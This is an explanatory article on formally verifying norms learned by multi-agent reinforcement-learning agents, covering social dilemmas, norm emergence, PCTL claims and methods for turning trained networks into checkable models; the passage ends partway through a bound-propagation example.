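# Formal verification of learned norms among reinforcement-learning agents

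## What a learned norm is and what a proof about it can say

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. Several such programs, or agents, can learn in one environment, and they sometimes settle into norms. A norm is a shared rule about what agents should do in given situations, often with a further rule for judging or sanctioning those who break it. Examples include taking turns at a scarce resource and punishing anyone who takes too much. A learned norm is one that arose from training or interaction without a designer writing it in. Formal verification means proving, by mathematical argument or by an algorithm that covers every case, that a system has a stated property. For learned norms, the aim is to prove before deployment that the norm will produce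 and sustain cooperation.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* describes problems of cooperation as those in which agents look for ways to improve their welfare jointly. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of driverless cars from competing companies. Each car is meant to move its own passengers quickly, but poor coordination causes congestion that slows everyone. The companies may have good reasons to keep their cars' reward functions private. A norm of the road could still form, as it does when human drivers honk at one another for bad driving, but nobody would have written it down.

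Computer scientists have studied written rules for agents for decades, under the names "social law" and "normative system". *Robust Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2008) describes a normative system as a set of constraints on agents' behaviour, meant to secure some desirable overall property. A social law is written before the agents start, but with a learned norm, somebody first has to work out what rule the agents are following.

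### The game and the policies

A proof needs an exact description of the world it is about, usually a Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) sets out its standard parts. The game has a set of agents, a set of states the world can be in, and a set of actions and a reward function for each agent. All agents act at once, and a transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and their actions. The game also needs a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An agent that receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on has a total payoff of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

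A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. In a trained agent, the policy is usually a neural network that takes an observation, such as an image of the surroundings, and produces a probability for each available action. The observation often covers only part of the environment's state.

The running example is a small Markov game in which two agents share a stock, such as fish in a pond. The stock has three levels, and play starts at level 2. At each step, each agent either harvests or waits.

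| Stock now | Who harvests | Stock next | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | nobody | 2 | none |
| 2 | one agent | 1 | 1 to the harvester |
| 2 | both | 0 | 1 each |
| 1 | nobody | 2 with probability 0.9, otherwise 1 | none |
| 1 | one agent | 0 | 1 to the harvester |
| 1 | both | 0 | 1 to one of them, by a coin toss |
| 0 | anyone or nobody | 0 for ever | none |

Under the norm, when the stock is at level 2, the agent whose turn it is harvests while the other waits, and the turn then passes. At level 1, neither agent harvests. The state therefore has to record whose turn it is as well as the stock, which makes five states: two for level 2, two for level 1, and collapse.

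The pond is a social dilemma, a situation in which individual and group interests conflict. The textbook version has two players who each either cooperate or defect. Suppose that helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. If both help, each gets R = 2. If neither does, each gets P = 0. If only one helps, the helper gets S = −1 and the other player gets T = 3. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the conditions that make this a dilemma. Mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection (R > P), being exploited (R > S), and an even chance of exploiting or being exploited (R > ½(S + T)). There must also be greed, where defecting against a cooperator yields more than cooperating (T > R), or fear, where defecting against a defector yields more than cooperating (P > S), or both. The helping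 game has both, which makes it a Prisoner's Dilemma. Greed alone gives the game of Chicken and fear alone the Stag Hunt, as *Fairness over Equality* (2026) notes.

Real dilemmas seldom come down to a single choice. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, argued that cooperativeness is a property of policies and not of elementary actions, so they modeled these dilemmas as Markov games. In the pond example, harvesting in turn is cooperative at level 2 but destroys the stock at level 1. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) uses the term "commons dilemma" for cases like this, where self-interested agents run down something they share. In a public goods dilemma, agents are tempted to enjoy what others provide without contributing.

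### How norms arise in training

Ordinary reinforcement learning makes no reference to norms. Each agent adjusts its policy to raise its own reward, but the other agents are part of its environment, so one agent's habits affect which actions earn the others reward. Once enough agents punish overuse, overuse no longer raises an agent's reward, and a pattern can take hold, though this isn't guaranteed. In a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle, *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) compared agents trained on the task reward alone with agents also rewarded for being predictable and for other norm-like conduct. The agents with only the task reward did worse and lacked the complementary roles that successful human pairs show. This result comes from one game, but it is consistent with the older experiments, in which the researchers also had to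 add something to the reward.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, set the content of the norm themselves and studied how agents learn to enforce and obey it. Each population had 12 agents with separate neural networks, and eight chosen at random played in each 1,000-step episode. The agents moved around a two-dimensional world eating berries worth 4 points each. One kind was poisonous and, 100 steps after an agent ate it, reduced the value of that agent's later berries to 1 point. The delay makes it hard to learn which kind is poisonous, because the agent has eaten many other berries by the time the poison takes effect. Agents could also fire a punishing beam, which took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target.

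The researchers compared three conditions. The first had no taboo, and punishing never earned points. In the "important rule" condition, eating a poisonous berry marked an agent with a colour change that the others could see, and hitting a marked agent earned the punisher a net 15 points. The "silly rule" condition kept that taboo and added an identical one on a harmless berry. The agents learned to avoid the poison in both conditions with taboos, but never in the one without. After the early stages, the group's total reward was also higher with taboos, even after subtracting the points lost through punishment.

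More surprisingly, the pointless taboo helped. Köster and colleagues split training into ten periods, and the silly-rule groups did better than the important-rule groups in the fourth, fifth and sixth (the sixth does not survive a correction for multiple comparisons). Their explanation is that more taboos lead to more violations, so agents get more practice at punishing and become skilled at it sooner, and swift punishment then teaches them to avoid the poison. To check this, they took agents out of training and placed each in an empty room with a single object. Agents from the silly-rule groups punished a marked player more readily and approached the poisonous berry less. However, the benefit appeared only in the middle of training, and agents earned a bonus for punishing that the experimenters had built into the environment. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that punishment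 would evolve.

Vinitsky and colleagues let the content of the norm emerge as well. Every agent has access to every punishment in the group, which is what "public sanctions" means. Each agent trains a classifier, a second network that predicts whether the group would punish the behaviour in view. The agent gets a small bonus for punishing in line with its classifier and, in the main experiments, a penalty twice as large for punishing against it. The researchers supplied no list of offences, so the classifier learns only from who punished whom and in what circumstances.

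Their main test was a game with 16 agents and three colours of berry. Each colour grows faster the larger its share of the field, so the group does best by planting only one colour. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and half from green, and planting earns nothing in itself. The group therefore has to settle on a colour and get agents to plant it. Vinitsky and colleagues measured total reward and the share of the most common colour. Over 20 runs that share rose above half on average, and total reward exceeded that of agents trained without the classifier, even after subtracting the penalties from punishment. The amount of punishment did not fall, so the gain must have come from a change in how the agents used it. Ten runs of a second game, where agents must agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, gave a similar result.

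Some groups settled on blue, a colour that no agent prefers. If early random behaviour includes some blue planting and some punishment of idlers, the classifiers learn the pattern and the bonus reinforces it. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to the arbitrariness of human norms.

As evidence that the norms last, the researchers report that planting patterns changed little late in training and that agents that departed from the dominant colour were more likely to be hit. But one run slid back into free-riding, and they call the norms only "seemingly stable". They also had to freeze the classifiers partway through training. When the classifiers kept learning, total reward rose early and then declined, possibly because agents had stopped committing an offence, so the classifiers got no new examples of it and lost the ability to classify it correctly.

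Later work gives agents less built-in help. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) presents an algorithm whose agents learn to assign reputations and act on them without predefined rules or extra reward. *NormGym* (2026) tests whether an agent entering an established community can learn its hidden norm by interacting with the members. The test set has 50 norms, on matters such as who may enter a place or how to divide a contested resource.

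### Compliance, effectiveness and stability

Given a written candidate norm for a group of trained agents, compliance means that the agents act on it. Effectiveness means that if the agents comply, the outcome is cooperative by a definition fixed beforehand. Stability means that no agent can gain by departing from the norm while the others follow it.

The helping game separates effectiveness from stability in two lines:

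- "Always help" gives each player 2, but a player who stops helping gets 3. The norm is effective and unstable.
- "Never help" gives each player 0, and a player who starts helping gets −1. The norm is stable and not cooperative.

Agents can fail to comply with a norm that is effective and stable as specified. Under a turn-taking norm, for example, one of the networks might still harvest at level 1 when it receives a rare observation that training hardly covered. Agents can also comply perfectly with a norm that is no use to anyone, such as "never help".

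Ågotnes and colleagues called compliance one of the most important and most ignored issues for normative systems. They asked whose compliance is necessary or sufficient for a system to be effective, and what proportion of the agents must comply. An engineer can at least try to build in obedience to written laws, but has to inspect a learned policy to see whether it complies.

Whether a norm is effective depends heavily on how cooperation was defined beforehand. The groups that planted blue solved their coordination problem and ate more as a result. Their norm is effective if cooperation means agreeing on one colour, but not if it means reaching the best outcome open to the group, since half the agents would earn double from red berries and the other half from green. The average reward does not show which definition a designer intended.

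In game theory, a set of policies is stable if it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no single agent can gain by switching to another policy. With two agents and V₁ for the first agent's expected payoff, the condition is V₁(π₁, π₂) ≥ V₁(π′, π₂) for every alternative policy π′, and likewise for the second agent. Tennenholtz's *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (1998) explicitly links stable social laws to equilibrium for agents that judge each option by its worst case. In the pond, an agent that harvests out of turn at level 2 gets 1 immediately but ends all later rewards, so whether it gains by doing this depends on γ.

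Sanctions are the usual way to make a norm stable. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* describes enforcement as a way to offset the benefit that agents may get from breaking a norm. But the punishing then has to be stable too. In the berry world, an agent gained 15 points for hitting a marked agent only because the environment credited it with 35. Without that credit, it would lose 20 points per hit and do better not to punish. The taboo held because the experimenters had built this reward into the environment.

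### What a proof covers

A formal proof shows that a property holds in a particular model under particular assumptions. The theorem of Fernandez and colleagues is a good example because its assumptions are explicit. It concerns agents that each plan as if all the others followed a default policy, such as standing still. Let E be the payoff an agent could expect if the others did follow that policy. An environment is α-robust if each agent still receives at least α times its E when all the agents carry out these plans together in the real game.

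Their smallest example is a two-by-two grid in which two agents start at opposite corners and each is rewarded for reaching the other's corner. If they collide, both get 0. Without a law, an agent can guarantee itself only 0, but under a law that allows only clockwise movement, both arrive and each gets 1.

The guarantee holds without exception if the designer knows the transition probabilities, rewards are positive, every agent obeys the law, and every agent follows an optimal plan for its simplified world. The proof establishes the law's effectiveness but assumes compliance, so it doesn't show whether an agent could profit by going anticlockwise.

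Proofs about compliance start from the trained networks. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a team as violating its specification if at least one agent violates its own. It measures the share of possible histories that lead each agent to undesired behaviour, and uses the worst agent's share as the figure for the team. Such a result could show that the networks follow a rule, but not whether the rule is a good one.

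A good average score in simulation does not rule out rare failures. Suppose the pond agents follow the norm, except that at each step spent at level 1 there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that one of them slips and harvests. The pair spends about 53 of every 100 steps at level 1, so a test of 100 episodes, each 100 steps long, would have about a 59% chance of showing no collapse. Even if one episode did collapse halfway through, the average reward would drop by only about half a percent. But over a million steps of continuous use, collapse is practically certain. An algorithm that examines every reachable state of the model, with these slips included, finds the path to collapse no matter how rarely the agents take it.

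The proof also misses anything left out of the model. If the analyst models the agents as perfectly obedient, the proof cannot reveal the slip. Different claims also depend on different assumptions. Complying agents never empty the pond, whatever the chance of regrowth, because nobody harvests at level 1, but how much they harvest in a year depends on that chance, set here at 0.9. A proof about trained networks applies only to the networks as they were when checked. Vinitsky and colleagues saw cooperation decay when their classifiers went on learning, so agents that keep training after deployment would need a new proof, or one that also covers the learning.

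## Writing down the claim to be proved

The claim "the turn-taking norm yields cooperation" is too vague to prove or refute. To make it precise, an analyst has to choose a measure of cooperation, set a threshold for it, and list the conditions under which the claim should hold.

### Measures of cooperation

For a single agent, total reward is the usual measure of success. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, argued that no single number can adequately track a group whose members have partly conflicting interests. Possible measures for a group include its total payoff as a share of the best it could achieve, the payoff of the worst-off agent, how often agents perform a cooperative act, and whether the shared resource survives.

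These measures can give conflicting results even in the pond example. The table gives their long-run values under four norms. The last row includes the rare slips at level 1 described earlier.

| Norm | Total harvest, as a share of the best possible | Harvest per step of the worse-off agent | Choices that are "wait" | Stock survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-taking | 100% | 0.24 | 76% | yes |
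| Only agent 1 harvests, and only at level 2 | 100% | 0 | 76% | yes |
| Nobody harvests | 0% | 0 | 100% | yes |
| Turn-taking with rare slips | 0% | 0 | 76% until collapse | no |

If only agent 1 harvests, total harvest and survival are as good as under turn-taking, but agent 2 gets nothing. If nobody harvests, the stock survives but no one benefits. Measuring cooperation by counting waits ranks never harvesting first, because every harvest then counts as selfish, even one taken in turn. Counting acts works better when the act nearly always helps the group. For example, in the game Cleanup, *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) counts the cells of waste that agents clean.

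Trained agents show similar conflicts. In Perolat and colleagues' game, agents collect apples, which grow back faster when more apples remain nearby and never grow back in an area stripped bare. An agent can also fire a beam that removes another agent from play for 25 steps. Late in training, the agents collected more apples and kept the stock alive for longer, but they also attacked each other more and more. The attacks relieved pressure on the apples by keeping part of the group out of play, and when the researchers disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable policies. The claim "the stock survives" would therefore be true of this group, but only because of the attacks. In a water-management model, *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management* (2020) found a different conflict. When all agents cooperated, one algorithm did better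 on total payoff and sustainability than the other algorithms with communication, but it shared the rewards less equally.

The exact formula matters too. Perolat and colleagues define equality among N agents with total rewards R₁, …, R_N as

E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ).

E is 1 when all agents receive equal rewards and 1/N when one agent takes everything, so with two agents, the norm under which only agent 1 harvests still scores one half. If nobody harvests, E is undefined. The sustainability measure is the average time at which agents collect rewards. Two pond agents that waited 99 steps and then both harvested would get the highest possible score over 100 steps and leave the pond empty. A claim about survival should therefore refer to the stock itself.

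Equality alone can also favour outcomes that are bad for everyone. *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three cars at a junction. A car that gets through safely receives 5 and a car that yields receives −5, but if all three yield, each receives −10 because of the delay. Crashes carry far larger penalties. Among the outcomes where no car can gain by changing its strategy alone, the one with the highest total payoff gives the cars 5, −5 and 5. If the cars can follow a shared random signal, the outcome with the smallest gap between their payoffs gives each car 0. Without a signal, the outcome with the smallest gap gives them about −9.3, −9.9 and −9.3, so every car does worse than in the unequal outcome. A threshold on the worst-off agent's payoff avoids this problem because it favours equality only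 when that agent benefits.

### Three claims in PCTL

Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, is a formal language for claims about what will happen and how likely it is. The analyst first labels the states of the model, for example marking the collapsed state "empty". El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León (2021), in *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors (Extended Version)*, build formulas from these labels, the ordinary logical connectives, the time operators "next", "until" and "until, within n steps", and a bound on probability. Two standard abbreviations make the formulas shorter: ◇ means "at some point" and □ means "at every point from now on". Three claims about the pond then look like this:

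- "The stock never collapses" becomes **P≥1(□ ¬empty)**. The sign ¬ means "not", and P≥1 means "with probability at least 1". The whole formula reads: with probability 1, at every point from now on, the pond is not empty.
- "The chance of collapse within 100 steps is below 1%" becomes **P<0.01(◇≤100 empty)**. The subscript on ◇ sets a deadline of 100 steps.
- "At any time, agent 1 has at least a 99% chance of a harvest within five steps" becomes **P≥1(□ P≥0.99(◇≤5 harvest₁))**, where "harvest₁" marks the states in which agent 1 harvests. The inner formula makes a claim about the future from one state, and the outer part requires it in every state that the agents reach.

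If both agents follow the turn-taking norm perfectly, all three claims are true. The claim about agent 1's harvests is hardest to satisfy just after agent 1 has harvested, because the stock then has to regrow, agent 2 has to harvest, and the stock has to regrow again. This happens within five steps with probability 99.6%. With the rare slips, "never collapses" is false, but the chance of collapse within 100 steps is about 0.5%, so the 1% claim is still true. The harvest claim becomes false because the agents can empty the pond, after which nobody harvests again. Under the norm that lets only agent 1 harvest, the harvest claim for agent 2 is false from the start.

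Claims about payoffs need an extra operator, R, for expected reward. R≥47(C≤100) means that the expected reward collected over 100 steps is at least 47. Turn-taking gives the pair 47.6. The best possible total is 48.6, which is higher because agents that know play will stop after 100 steps do best to strip the pond at the end. The norm therefore achieves 98% of the best total, but the analyst has to compute that total separately and put the threshold into the formula. To protect the worst-off agent, the analyst writes one formula for each agent, for example that each can expect at least 23. El Mqirmi and colleagues avoid this issue by assuming that all agents share a single reward, so the total and the worst-off payoff are the same. Their list of operators doesn't include a long-run average, so a claim about the long-run rate of cooperative acts needs either a finite horizon or a more expressive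 language.

A formula can have correct syntax and still fail to express the intended claim. In an example from El Mqirmi and colleagues, three agents collect flags while trying not to get caught by cameras. The formula P<0.15(◇ captured_all) limits the chance that all three get caught. Separate formulas limit the chance to 0.15 for agent 1 and 0.3 for each of the others. These formulas allow a chance of almost 0.75 that at least one agent gets caught, since it might be that no two agents are ever caught in the same run. An analyst who wants to limit the chance of any capture has to write a formula for that event.

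### The assumptions behind a claim

The claim also has to include the assumptions built into the model. Take the claim that the pond has less than a 1% chance of collapse within 100 steps:

- Who complies: the claim needs both agents to follow the norm. If one of them harvests at every opportunity, the pond is empty within two steps.
- What agents observe: each agent has to see the stock level and whose turn it is. An agent that mistakes level 2 for level 1 merely misses a harvest, but one that makes the opposite mistake on its turn empties the pond.
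- Error rates: with 1 slip in 10,000 steps at level 1, the chance of collapse is about 0.5%. With 1 in 1,000 it is about 5%, and the claim is false.
- Number of agents: suppose ten agents share the pond, and each slips as often as each of the two did. The chance of collapse rises to about 2.6%.
- Horizon: with two agents and the original error rate, the chance of collapse over 1,000 steps is about 5%.

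Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) also point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy can pass a local check at every step and still become unsafe over a long run as errors build up. They distinguish methods that examine one decision at a time from methods that follow sequences of states and actions. Only the second group can directly prove a claim such as "no collapse within 100 steps".

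Farooq and Iqbal (2026) give an example of such a list in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*. They checked drone teams against a 1% limit on the chance of a collision and report a chance of 0.3%. This is an average over random starting positions on a 20-by-20 grid, so some starts could be riskier. The result also depends on the assumptions that neighbouring drones behave as they did in 1,000 recorded runs and that each drone departs from its predicted action at a measured rate. The teams had five to seven drones, and the model covers up to 200 steps.

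The number of drones matters because Farooq and Iqbal add up the collision risk of every pair. Seven drones make 21 pairs, and the total risk is 0.41%. For ten drones, which make 45 pairs, they estimate a total of about 1.35%, which is above the limit even though each pair is still safe. They also put the worst-case error from their model of the neighbours at 1.68 percentage points for seven drones, and conclude that the total stays well below 1%. That conclusion does not follow, because adding this error to the 0.41% total gives 2.09%. Their simulations of the original networks gave 0.38%, which supports the estimate but does not bound the worst case.

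With its assumptions included, the pond claim is long but can be checked: "If both agents follow the turn-taking norm, see the stock and the turn correctly, and together slip at most once in 10,000 steps at level 1, then starting from a full stock the chance of collapse within 100 steps is below 1%."

### Avoiding collisions is not cooperation

Safety properties state that something bad does not happen. They are often the easiest to write down, but they are also easy to satisfy by doing nothing, so agents that are proved never to collide may still fail completely at their task. The three cars avoid every crash if they all yield, but each receives a penalty of 10. Drones that start in different cells and never move will never collide.

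Farooq and Iqbal sort their 18 PCTL properties into safety, liveness (something good eventually happens) and cooperation. Sixteen held, including all five safety properties, so a report on safety alone would have missed both failures.

The label "cooperation" also needs checking. One of their conditions is that another drone passes on the message "target found" within ten steps of a discovery. Another, intended to capture division of labour, requires the drone farthest from its target to be more than twice as far away as the nearest one, but a drone idling in a corner could help to satisfy this condition. Both conditions describe behaviour that often accompanies teamwork, and proving that they hold doesn't show whether the team did well.

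Safety and success are clearer as separate claims. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fixes one safety specification for the whole team and then looks for the joint policy with the highest team reward among those that always satisfy it. For the pond, the corresponding claims would be that the stock survives and that each agent can expect at least 23 harvests in 100 steps.

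### One constraint per agent

The rule mentioned earlier from *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, that a team fails if any agent violates its own constraint, has a precise form. The agents' networks are recurrent, meaning that they carry an internal memory of what has happened so far. Let oᵢ be what agent i observes now, hᵢ a memory state that could really arise by this point, and fᵢ a score that is zero or negative when the agent picks an undesired action. The definition is then:

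the team violates its specification ⇔ for some agent i and some feasible hᵢ, fᵢ(hᵢ, oᵢ) ≤ 0.

The advantage is that the analyst can check each agent separately and in parallel. If each of ten agents had 1,000 possible memory states, separate checks would cover 10,000 cases, while checking every combination would cover 10³⁰. Separate checks made it possible to test teams of two agents that have to push a box together, with the constraint that an agent in front of the box should push. On average, about 1.2% of feasible histories led to a violation on a 10-by-10 grid and about 1.7% on a 20-by-20 grid.

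The constraint works here because each agent can recognise from its own position when it should push. But an agent that never goes to the box never violates it, and the box stays where it is. Other joint failures are also out of reach:

- Actions that are harmless alone can be harmful together. If the pond constraint is "never harvest at level 1", two agents that both harvest at level 2 satisfy it and empty the pond in one step.
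- Some jobs need somebody, but not everybody. If each agent must clean a polluted river, all of them clean when one would be enough. If no agent in particular must clean, the river may stay dirty without anyone breaking a rule.
- A fair division is a comparison between agents over time, so a check of one agent's next action cannot establish it.

A good norm can turn a joint requirement into individual ones. Under turn-taking, each agent must harvest only at level 2 and only on its turn, which it can do by itself. But someone still has to prove that the pond survives when both agents comply.

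Using the worst agent's figure for the whole team also underestimates the risk when the team fails if any member fails. If each of ten agents violated its constraint with probability 1%, independently of the others, the team's figure would be 1%, but the chance of at least one violation would be about 9.6%. The maximum is still useful for finding the weakest agent.

Marchesini and Marzari, who wrote the recurrent-network paper, also co-wrote the survey mentioned above. The survey repeats the definition and lists as an open question when separate checks are enough to guarantee the team's safety. Splitting a team requirement into individual ones is also hard in practice. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that follow formal specifications, notes that it is unclear how to do this for two of the methods it covers. The shielding method described above starts from the joint specification,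 restricts each agent's actions, and certifies that every joint run the restrictions allow satisfies the specification. This covers harmful combinations such as the double harvest, but the method applies only to safety requirements.

### More than one cooperative outcome

Suppose one developer trains a pair of pond agents in which agent 1 takes the first turn, and another developer trains a pair in which agent 2 does. Both pairs pass every check above. If agent 1 from the first pair meets agent 2 from the second, both harvest at the first step and empty the pond. "The agents comply with a cooperative norm" is true of each original pair, but the two pairs follow different norms.

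The problem is worse when the agents prefer different norms. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) study a game in which two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each, and if their choices differ, they get nothing. Both choosing B gives the higher total, 5 against 4, while both choosing S is better for the worst-off player, 2 against 1. Using a shared coin toss to decide between these two outcomes gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximise the product of the expected payoffs, another standard criterion. An impartial designer could defend any of these three options. Stastny and colleagues use "normative disagreement" for the case where developers train agents separately on conflicting criteria.

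They tested two learning algorithms designed to produce cooperation. One takes an explicit criterion of group welfare, learns to cooperate by it, and punishes partners that depart from it. They compared agents trained together with agents trained separately. An outcome received full marks if it was the best under any of the criteria in use, so neither side lost points merely for its standard of fairness.

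Separately trained agents usually cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a similar coin-collecting game, both of which have one cooperative outcome that stands out. In the repeated B-or-S game and a coin game with unequal benefits, they did slightly worse when they had trained on the same criterion and much worse when their criteria differed. The B-or-S result is especially clear because no player can gain by failing to coordinate, so greed cannot explain the failure. In the unequal coin game, some agents also treated a partner's attempt at a fairer split as cheating and punished it.

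The evidence has gaps. Stastny and colleagues discarded runs of the B-or-S game in which training for the highest total produced the equal outcome instead. In the unequal coin game, one of the algorithms produced mostly egalitarian agents, so the "different criteria" groups differed little and showed little extra failure. The players also knew each other's rewards, which competing companies might not reveal.

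To fix this, the researchers gave each agent a set of acceptable criteria and let it switch when its partner seemed to follow another one. Coordination then failed only when the two agents' sets had nothing in common. But a flexible agent that meets a stubborn one ends up with the stubborn agent's preferred outcome. When both outcomes are equilibria and each player insists on its favourite, neither can do better than it would have done by accepting the other's. In the B-or-S game, this limits the first player to at most 2 and the second to at most 1, and both actually get 0.

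A claim about agents from different developers should therefore name the norm that all of them follow, or cover every mixture of norms the agents might follow. If nobody can settle which outcome is best, the analyst can still claim that the agents will achieve what all acceptable outcomes have in common. In the B-or-S game, this means that the players coordinate and each gets at least 1 per round. Separately trained agents that insist on different outcomes do not satisfy even this weaker claim.

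## Turning trained networks into a model that can be checked

A model checker works on a finite list of states, with a probability for each possible next state. A trained policy does not come in that form. It is a neural network with thousands of numerical weights, and no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "never harvest at level 1". An analyst can bridge the gap in three ways:

- Extract a readable rule from the agents' behaviour and check the rule in place of the networks. This copes with large networks and long runs, and it gives people a norm they can read. The proof is then about the rule, so someone still has to show that the networks follow it.
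- Query the networks in every state they can reach and record their actions in the model. This is the best choice when the environment is finite and fairly small and the agents have no memory, because the model then contains the networks' own actions.
- Reason about the arithmetic inside the networks. This suits agents with memory or with continuous observations, but so far only for small networks and short runs.

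### Extracting a readable rule

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. For the pond, two questions are enough: "Is the stock at level 2?" and "Is it my turn?" The agent harvests if both answers are yes and waits otherwise. To get a tree from a network, the analyst records the network's action in many situations, then runs a standard algorithm to pick the questions that best separate the actions. Fidelity is the share of new situations in which the tree and the network choose the same action.

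A tree describes what an agent does without separating norms from preferences. An agent might leave apples alone because a rule forbids taking them or because it has no use for them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan infer the norms themselves in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024). They define a norm as a function that takes an agent's history and returns 1 for a violation and 0 for compliance. A prohibition forbids certain actions when they would have a specified result, such as moving onto a cell with apples in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when the river is more than 30% polluted, an agent in the cleaner role must clean it within 20 steps.

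The observer assumes that the other agents pursue their own rewards while obeying some shared set of norms N. It gives each candidate norm a starting probability and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(N | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | N) × P(N).

The evidence comes mainly from rewards that agents pass up. Suppose an observer of the pond initially gives the norm "never harvest at level 1" a 5% probability. The observer expects an agent to wait at level 1 half the time without the norm and 99% of the time with it. After seeing ten waits in a row, the observer raises the norm's probability to 98%.

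This method can only find norms on the list of candidates, and it depends on the assumption about what agents would do without a norm. A network might wait at level 1 because it never learned that harvesting there earns reward, and the observer would see the same ten waits. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also observed agents that plan with an explicit model of the world and started with a strong belief in the norms, so their work does not show how well the method infers norms from trained networks. Their framework also allows for a certain rate of violations, so although a norm inferred with 98% confidence is a good candidate, the networks could still break it occasionally.

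Extracted rules may also need editing before they are useful. Abdul Kadir, Selamat and Krejcar (2024), in *Norm Augmented Reinforcement Learning Agents With Synthesized Normative Rules*, extracted rules from reinforcement learners and fed them back by adjusting the values that agents assign to their actions. The agents improved only when the researchers used rules extracted off-line and then edited. Editing is fine when agents will learn from the rules, but it creates a problem for verification because an edited rule no longer describes what the original networks do. The analyst then has to measure the rule's fidelity again.

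### Querying the networks in every reachable state

If the agents have no memory, an analyst can skip the translation. *Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods* (Gross, Schmidl and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that starts from the initial state and gives each network its observation of that state. The method combines the networks' chosen actions into a joint action, adds the states that this action can lead to, and repeats the process for each new state until no more appear. The result is called an induced Markov chain, a model in which every state has fixed probabilities for the next one because the networks' actions have settled all the choices.

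In the pond example, the analyst starts at level 2 with agent 1's turn. Network 1 outputs "harvest" and network 2 outputs "wait", which leads to level 1 with agent 2's turn. There both networks output "wait", so the chain moves to level 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays at level 1. If the networks comply with the norm, the analyst finds four states, none of which is the empty pond. If either network outputs "harvest" at level 1, the chain includes the empty pond and the probability of reaching it.

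Leaving out actions the agents never take can make the model much smaller. In a job-scheduling environment with a separate network for each machine, the full model had about 10.3 million states and 2 billion transitions, and an ordinary model checker ran out of memory after 22 minutes. The chain induced by the networks had only about 11,600 states. Building and checking it took two hours and twenty minutes and gave a probability of 0.58 that the machines finish all jobs. In a much smaller environment with three trains, the checker could also handle the full model. The best possible joint policy gets all the trains to their stations with probability 0.99, and the trained networks matched it. An analyst can use such a comparison to set a threshold for cooperation.

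The method still works only for a limited number of agents. Gross and colleagues tested this with the dining philosophers, a problem in which agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. An agent needs both adjacent forks to eat, and a run ends if two agents grab the same fork or one starves. The method handled up to 18 agents, but with 19 the model was too large to load.

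With three agents, the networks had learned to share the forks so well that the chance of a run ever ending was 0 if the agents' observations were exact. When an attacker could shift each number in those observations by up to 0.1, the chance rose to 1.

The method can also miss rare slips. Gross and colleagues handle a policy that chooses at random by always taking its most probable action. A pond network that harvests at level 1 with probability 0.0001 would therefore look perfectly obedient, and the collapse would be missing from the chain. To include it, the analyst has to add a branch for every action with a positive probability. With two actions per agent, n agents can produce 2ⁿ branches from each state.

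Farooq and Iqbal, who chose decision trees for their drones, describe induced chains as limited to single agents, but Gross and colleagues had already extended them to several agents. Memory is a stronger reason to avoid induced chains. An agent with memory can act differently in the same environment state depending on what happened earlier, so the chain needs a separate state for every combination of environment state and memory state. The drones' training algorithm is recurrent, meant for networks with memory.

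### Reasoning about the network directly

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) works with the networks' equations. The agents may have memory, and the environment gives a set of possible next states without probabilities. The method can therefore prove claims about every possible run, such as "the pond is never empty", but not claims such as "the chance of collapse is below 1%". The networks must be piecewise linear, most commonly built from units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

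The cheapest technique is bound propagation. The analyst starts with the range of each input and works out the range of each unit in turn, one time step after another. A small example from the paper has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which may take any value between 0 and 1 at each step, and a memory z that starts at 0:

a = max(0, x₂ − x₁), b = max(0, x₁ + x₂), new z = max(0, a − b + old z).

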